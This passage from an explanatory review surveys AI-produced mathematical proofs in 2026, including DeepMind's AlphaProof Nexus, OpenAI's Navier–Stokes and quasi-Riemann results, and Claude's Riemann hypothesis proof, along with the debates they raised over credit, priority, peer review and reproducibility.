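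Pablo Haya, who studies language processing at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told SMC España that the paper's main value is its method, which he argues offers a systematic way to produce mathematical discoveries. In his view, the leading AI companies had almost monopolized this ability. DeepMind is one of those companies and has not released the full system, so the paper alone did not end the near-monopoly. Haya's point applies better to the basic agent, because anyone who pays for a commercial language model can build something similar, as Meta's researchers did with h1.

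Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia was critical, warning in the same collection that headlines about AI solving problems "stuck for decades" make it easy to believe in inevitable progress. He saw a sadly familiar pattern in AI in the paper's technical details, with a dazzling display of technical ability. His caution about the headlines is reasonable because a problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty. For example, a small change to a 1970 construction would have answered both of the parts of Problem 12 that the agent settled 56 years later.

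Thomas Bloom's remarks on individual problems are better evidence of the nine proofs' mathematical value than these comments, because Bloom knows the Erdős problems well and examined what each proof had settled. None of the comments is a specialist's assessment of the proofs.

### How the paper fares against Tao's objections

Terence Tao criticized the evidence for AI's mathematical abilities in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom list four shortcomings from the lecture and add a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models. AlphaProof Nexus avoids some of them:

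| Objection | DeepMind's work on AlphaProof Nexus |
|---|---|
| Companies announce successes but not failures | Includes the failures in both large runs, but not in most of the case studies |
| They leave out the costs | Gives the cost of successful searches, but not of failed ones |
| They don't make clear how much people helped | The agent searched alone in the large runs, but people corrected the wording of two Erdős problems and helped much more in the case studies |
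| The solution may already be in the literature | Other mathematicians found closely related earlier work on problems 12 and 846 |
| Different models don't attempt the same problems | Compares only Google's models, but the published Lean statements let others run their own tests |

The complete list of attempts is the paper's clearest advantage over most announcements of 2026.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

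The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f        ∇ · u = 0
```

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

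On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, against 480 for ten AlphaProof Nexus subagents running for 48 hours, the limit in DeepMind's comparison of its agents.

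The editors' introduction to Schmitt and colleagues describes OpenAI's result as a special case, not a solution of the whole problem. But the Clay Institute's official description requires a proof of only one of four statements, two of which allow an outside force, so OpenAI's result appears to qualify. The case with no outside force (f = 0) remained open for another ten weeks. It is harder because mathematicians can't choose a force that drives the fluid towards a blow-up.

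The dispute is about where the method came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, which raised the possibility that his prompts had influenced the solution. OpenAI denies seeing the unpublished work and says the prompts could not have influenced its model.

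Outsiders can't settle this from the proof, because Lean checks an argument without showing who first thought of it. The relevant evidence is in OpenAI's records of what its staff knew and which data it used for training. Similar proofs don't establish copying either. AlphaProof Nexus and an OpenAI model used the same formula for Erdős problem 846, but both may have started from a curve familiar in geometry. Similarity is stronger evidence of copying when the method is unusual and its inventors have not published it.

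On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without an outside force, which Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The proof shows that their own research led to a stronger theorem, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew in September.

The dispute matters to anyone who uses a company's model for unpublished research, although it does not involve DeepMind's system. The experts who commented on AlphaProof Nexus for the Science Media Center Germany advised researchers to consider data protection.

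### The 722 manuscripts and peer review

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger. Villatoro (2026) reports in *La marabunta de demostraciones matemáticas de OpenAI* that the 722 manuscripts cover 372 families of problems, out of about 4,000 that the company attempted. This is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress. AlphaProof Nexus had a similar rate on the OEIS conjectures, but those problems were generally far more modest.

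OpenAI's method was also simpler than DeepMind's. According to Spektrum's *KI und Mathematik*, OpenAI attributed each of the 372 results to one agent working from one prompt, whereas AlphaProof Nexus ran ten subagents on a problem for up to 3,000 episodes. The October results support DeepMind's expectation that better models would reduce the need for elaborate agents, although OpenAI's model had many other advantages over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

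One of the papers proves the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. These points, called zeros, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that their real parts stay below some fixed number θ less than 1.

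This weaker claim still limits the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes up to N to roughly N^θ. Before this, mathematicians could prove only that the error is smaller than N by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N. The proof stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist, told the reporter, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal".

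The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three out of 722 is a small proportion, but it includes only the errors found within a day. Lean would reject a formal proof that depended on a wrong sign. But only about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and some of that code proved only part of a paper's claims, so someone has to check the remaining claims by reading the arguments.

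Reviewers already had more papers than they could keep up with. Schmitt reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have roughly doubled in two years, partly because of AI. Schmitt also reports that the server now allows each person only two submissions a month, a rate at which one person would need 30 years to submit 722 papers.

The AlphaProof Nexus paper went through journal review, which left its main counts unchanged. Readers of the Erdős problems website contributed more visible corrections, such as to the wording of problems 125 and 741(i). Their corrections are a reason to release proofs early, but early release worked because specialists had only nine results to examine. They can't give 372 new results the same attention in a few weeks.

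### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that the companies use famous problems as a benchmark when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a person who solved a hard problem usually had to understand something new about it, but a company that aims only for solutions can get them without that understanding.

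Haya summarizes a related argument by Tao that mathematicians who try to prove a theorem learn which approaches fail and why, and that this knowledge can be as valuable as the proof. If an AI system does the searching, nobody learns it. In *Los genios de "lápiz y papel" contra la máquina insaciable*, Martínez Ron (2026) found that many specialists were worried in September that the race between companies could damage the way science produces knowledge.

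David Bessis had made the case in April, before any of these announcements, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" and not theorems by themselves. Bessis's second-best theorem was easy to prove once he had found the right preliminary ideas, so the proof was the smaller part of the work.

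Bessis had already left academia when he announced his favourite theorem in a remark on a conference slide, and he never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do so, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. AI companies could have the same effect on a larger scale if they publish hundreds of results that are correct but hard to read. A mathematician who spends a year finding a clear proof of one of them may get little credit. Collas (2026) partly blames the institutions of mathematics, which have never found a way to reward the work that leads to a theorem.

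Other mathematicians disagree that companies should leave open problems alone. András Juhász of the University of Oxford admits he fears for his own job, but in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research. He thinks mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Schmitt also considers mathematical questions a common good that nobody should reserve.

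The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compares this to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had requested all those identities. He agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. He also thinks human understanding should stay central, because people could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they understood them.

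How much AlphaProof Nexus's proofs add to understanding depends heavily on the form they take, and the record is mixed. Bloom generalized its argument for problem 138, and two Yale researchers extended its optimization proof by hand, in both cases working from a readable version. Most of the OEIS proofs exist only as Lean code, and nobody has reported building on them. 张 notes the worry that heavy use of AI will weaken people's motivation to explore problems, and the team's reply that even failed attempts can help mathematicians. That reply rests mainly on testimony from the team's own collaborators.

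The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes how, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. He posted four pages of text and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Reading the archive nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. People can trust the result because Lean checks it, but they will need a much shorter account to understand why the hypothesis is true.

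Experts told the New York Times that the upheaval would be hardest on graduate students about to join the profession. Many of them learn to do research by working on modest open problems, which AI can now settle cheaply, as the OEIS conjectures show. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, is pessimistic about the future of the profession, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He announced the same month that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

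### Public proofs from a private system

Schmitt praises DeepMind for publishing its Erdős proofs both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical language, but outsiders can't run the system that found them. To judge how much this matters, it helps to separate three things that Jiang and colleagues describe as distinct forms of reproducibility:

- *Rebuilding the formal proof.* Anyone can compile the published Lean files and check them again.
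- *Reconstructing the argument independently.* Mathematicians can do this for the proofs that the team wrote out in prose.
- *Rerunning the process.* Only DeepMind can do this with agent D.

The first two are enough to establish the theorems. A number theorist who wants to use the result about problem 125 doesn't need Gemini's search history. But checking claims about the system's abilities requires rerunning it, and outsiders can't confirm that agent D would settle nine statements again or find out how many it would settle with a newer model.

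DeepMind partly makes up for this by publishing enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the basic agent. But to repeat the experiment exactly, they would also need the same Gemini model, which Google could withdraw at any time.

Companies may have good reasons to keep a system private, such as the cost of running it or the value of AlphaProof to competitors. This still puts university groups at a disadvantage, because they can check a company's proofs but can't use the system on their own questions unless the company invites them to, as DeepMind did with Gergely Bérczi and Mario Krenn.

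### Who gets the credit

The Leiden Declaration was an early attempt to set rules. Fortune (2026) reports that 16 researchers from 15 universities published it in June, calling for safeguards on transparency, attribution and peer review. Thousands of mathematicians have since signed it. The declaration reserves credit for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

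AI companies differ in how they credit AI in their papers. DeepMind's preprint has twenty human authors and treats AlphaProof Nexus as a tool. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* reports that when OpenAI published its ten results in August, it expressed respect for the declaration's signatories and said that attribution must honestly reflect how each result came about. OpenAI also published the model's account of its reasoning, which can help readers see what the model contributed.

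By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article on authorship. A list of authors alone doesn't show whether a model corrected the English or found the proof.

An author list also leaves out many of the people behind a result like problem 125. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed the question, and Bloom's website kept mathematicians aware of it. Contributors to Formal Conjectures stated it in Lean, and volunteers wrote the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. Gemini found the argument with AlphaProof's help, in a program that DeepMind's engineers designed. Mathematicians have always relied on earlier work without naming its creators as co-authors, but in the past the listed authors had clearly found the proof themselves.

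The Clay Institute has not decided who would receive its $1 million prize if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules were written before this kind of AI existed, according to *Math* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

### What AI had proved by December 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder tried to measure the change. The analysis ranks open problems by how often mathematics papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

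The six months began after DeepMind's preprint came out, so the 32 don't include its nine Erdős results. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how deep it is. But it avoids a weakness of counts based on the Erdős catalogue, where many of the solved problems had attracted little attention.

In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three-dimensional space. According to the conjecture, if a map whose coordinates are given by polynomials changes all small volumes by the same nonzero factor, polynomials can also undo it. But djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

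Expert forecasts were soon outdated. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The post mentions that Anthropic had just published Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. About three months later, Alpöge and Claude had a complete proof. Navier–Stokes has also been solved, leaving four of the seven Millennium Prize Problems open.

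DeepMind's remarks about the limits of its system should also be read with their date in mind, for the same reason. In May, the team thought that problems requiring extensive new theory were well beyond its agents, and the version published in Science in October still included this assessment. Two days before that version appeared, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. In Aaronson's account of the release, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

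The team's remark may still be true of AlphaProof Nexus with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is no longer true of AI in general. Schmitt pointed to other weaknesses in October, saying that models were not yet very good at developing mathematical ideas, opening up new areas of research or explaining their results clearly, though he expected all three to improve. The large runs of AlphaProof Nexus tested none of these abilities, because people posed all the questions and wrote the readable proofs.
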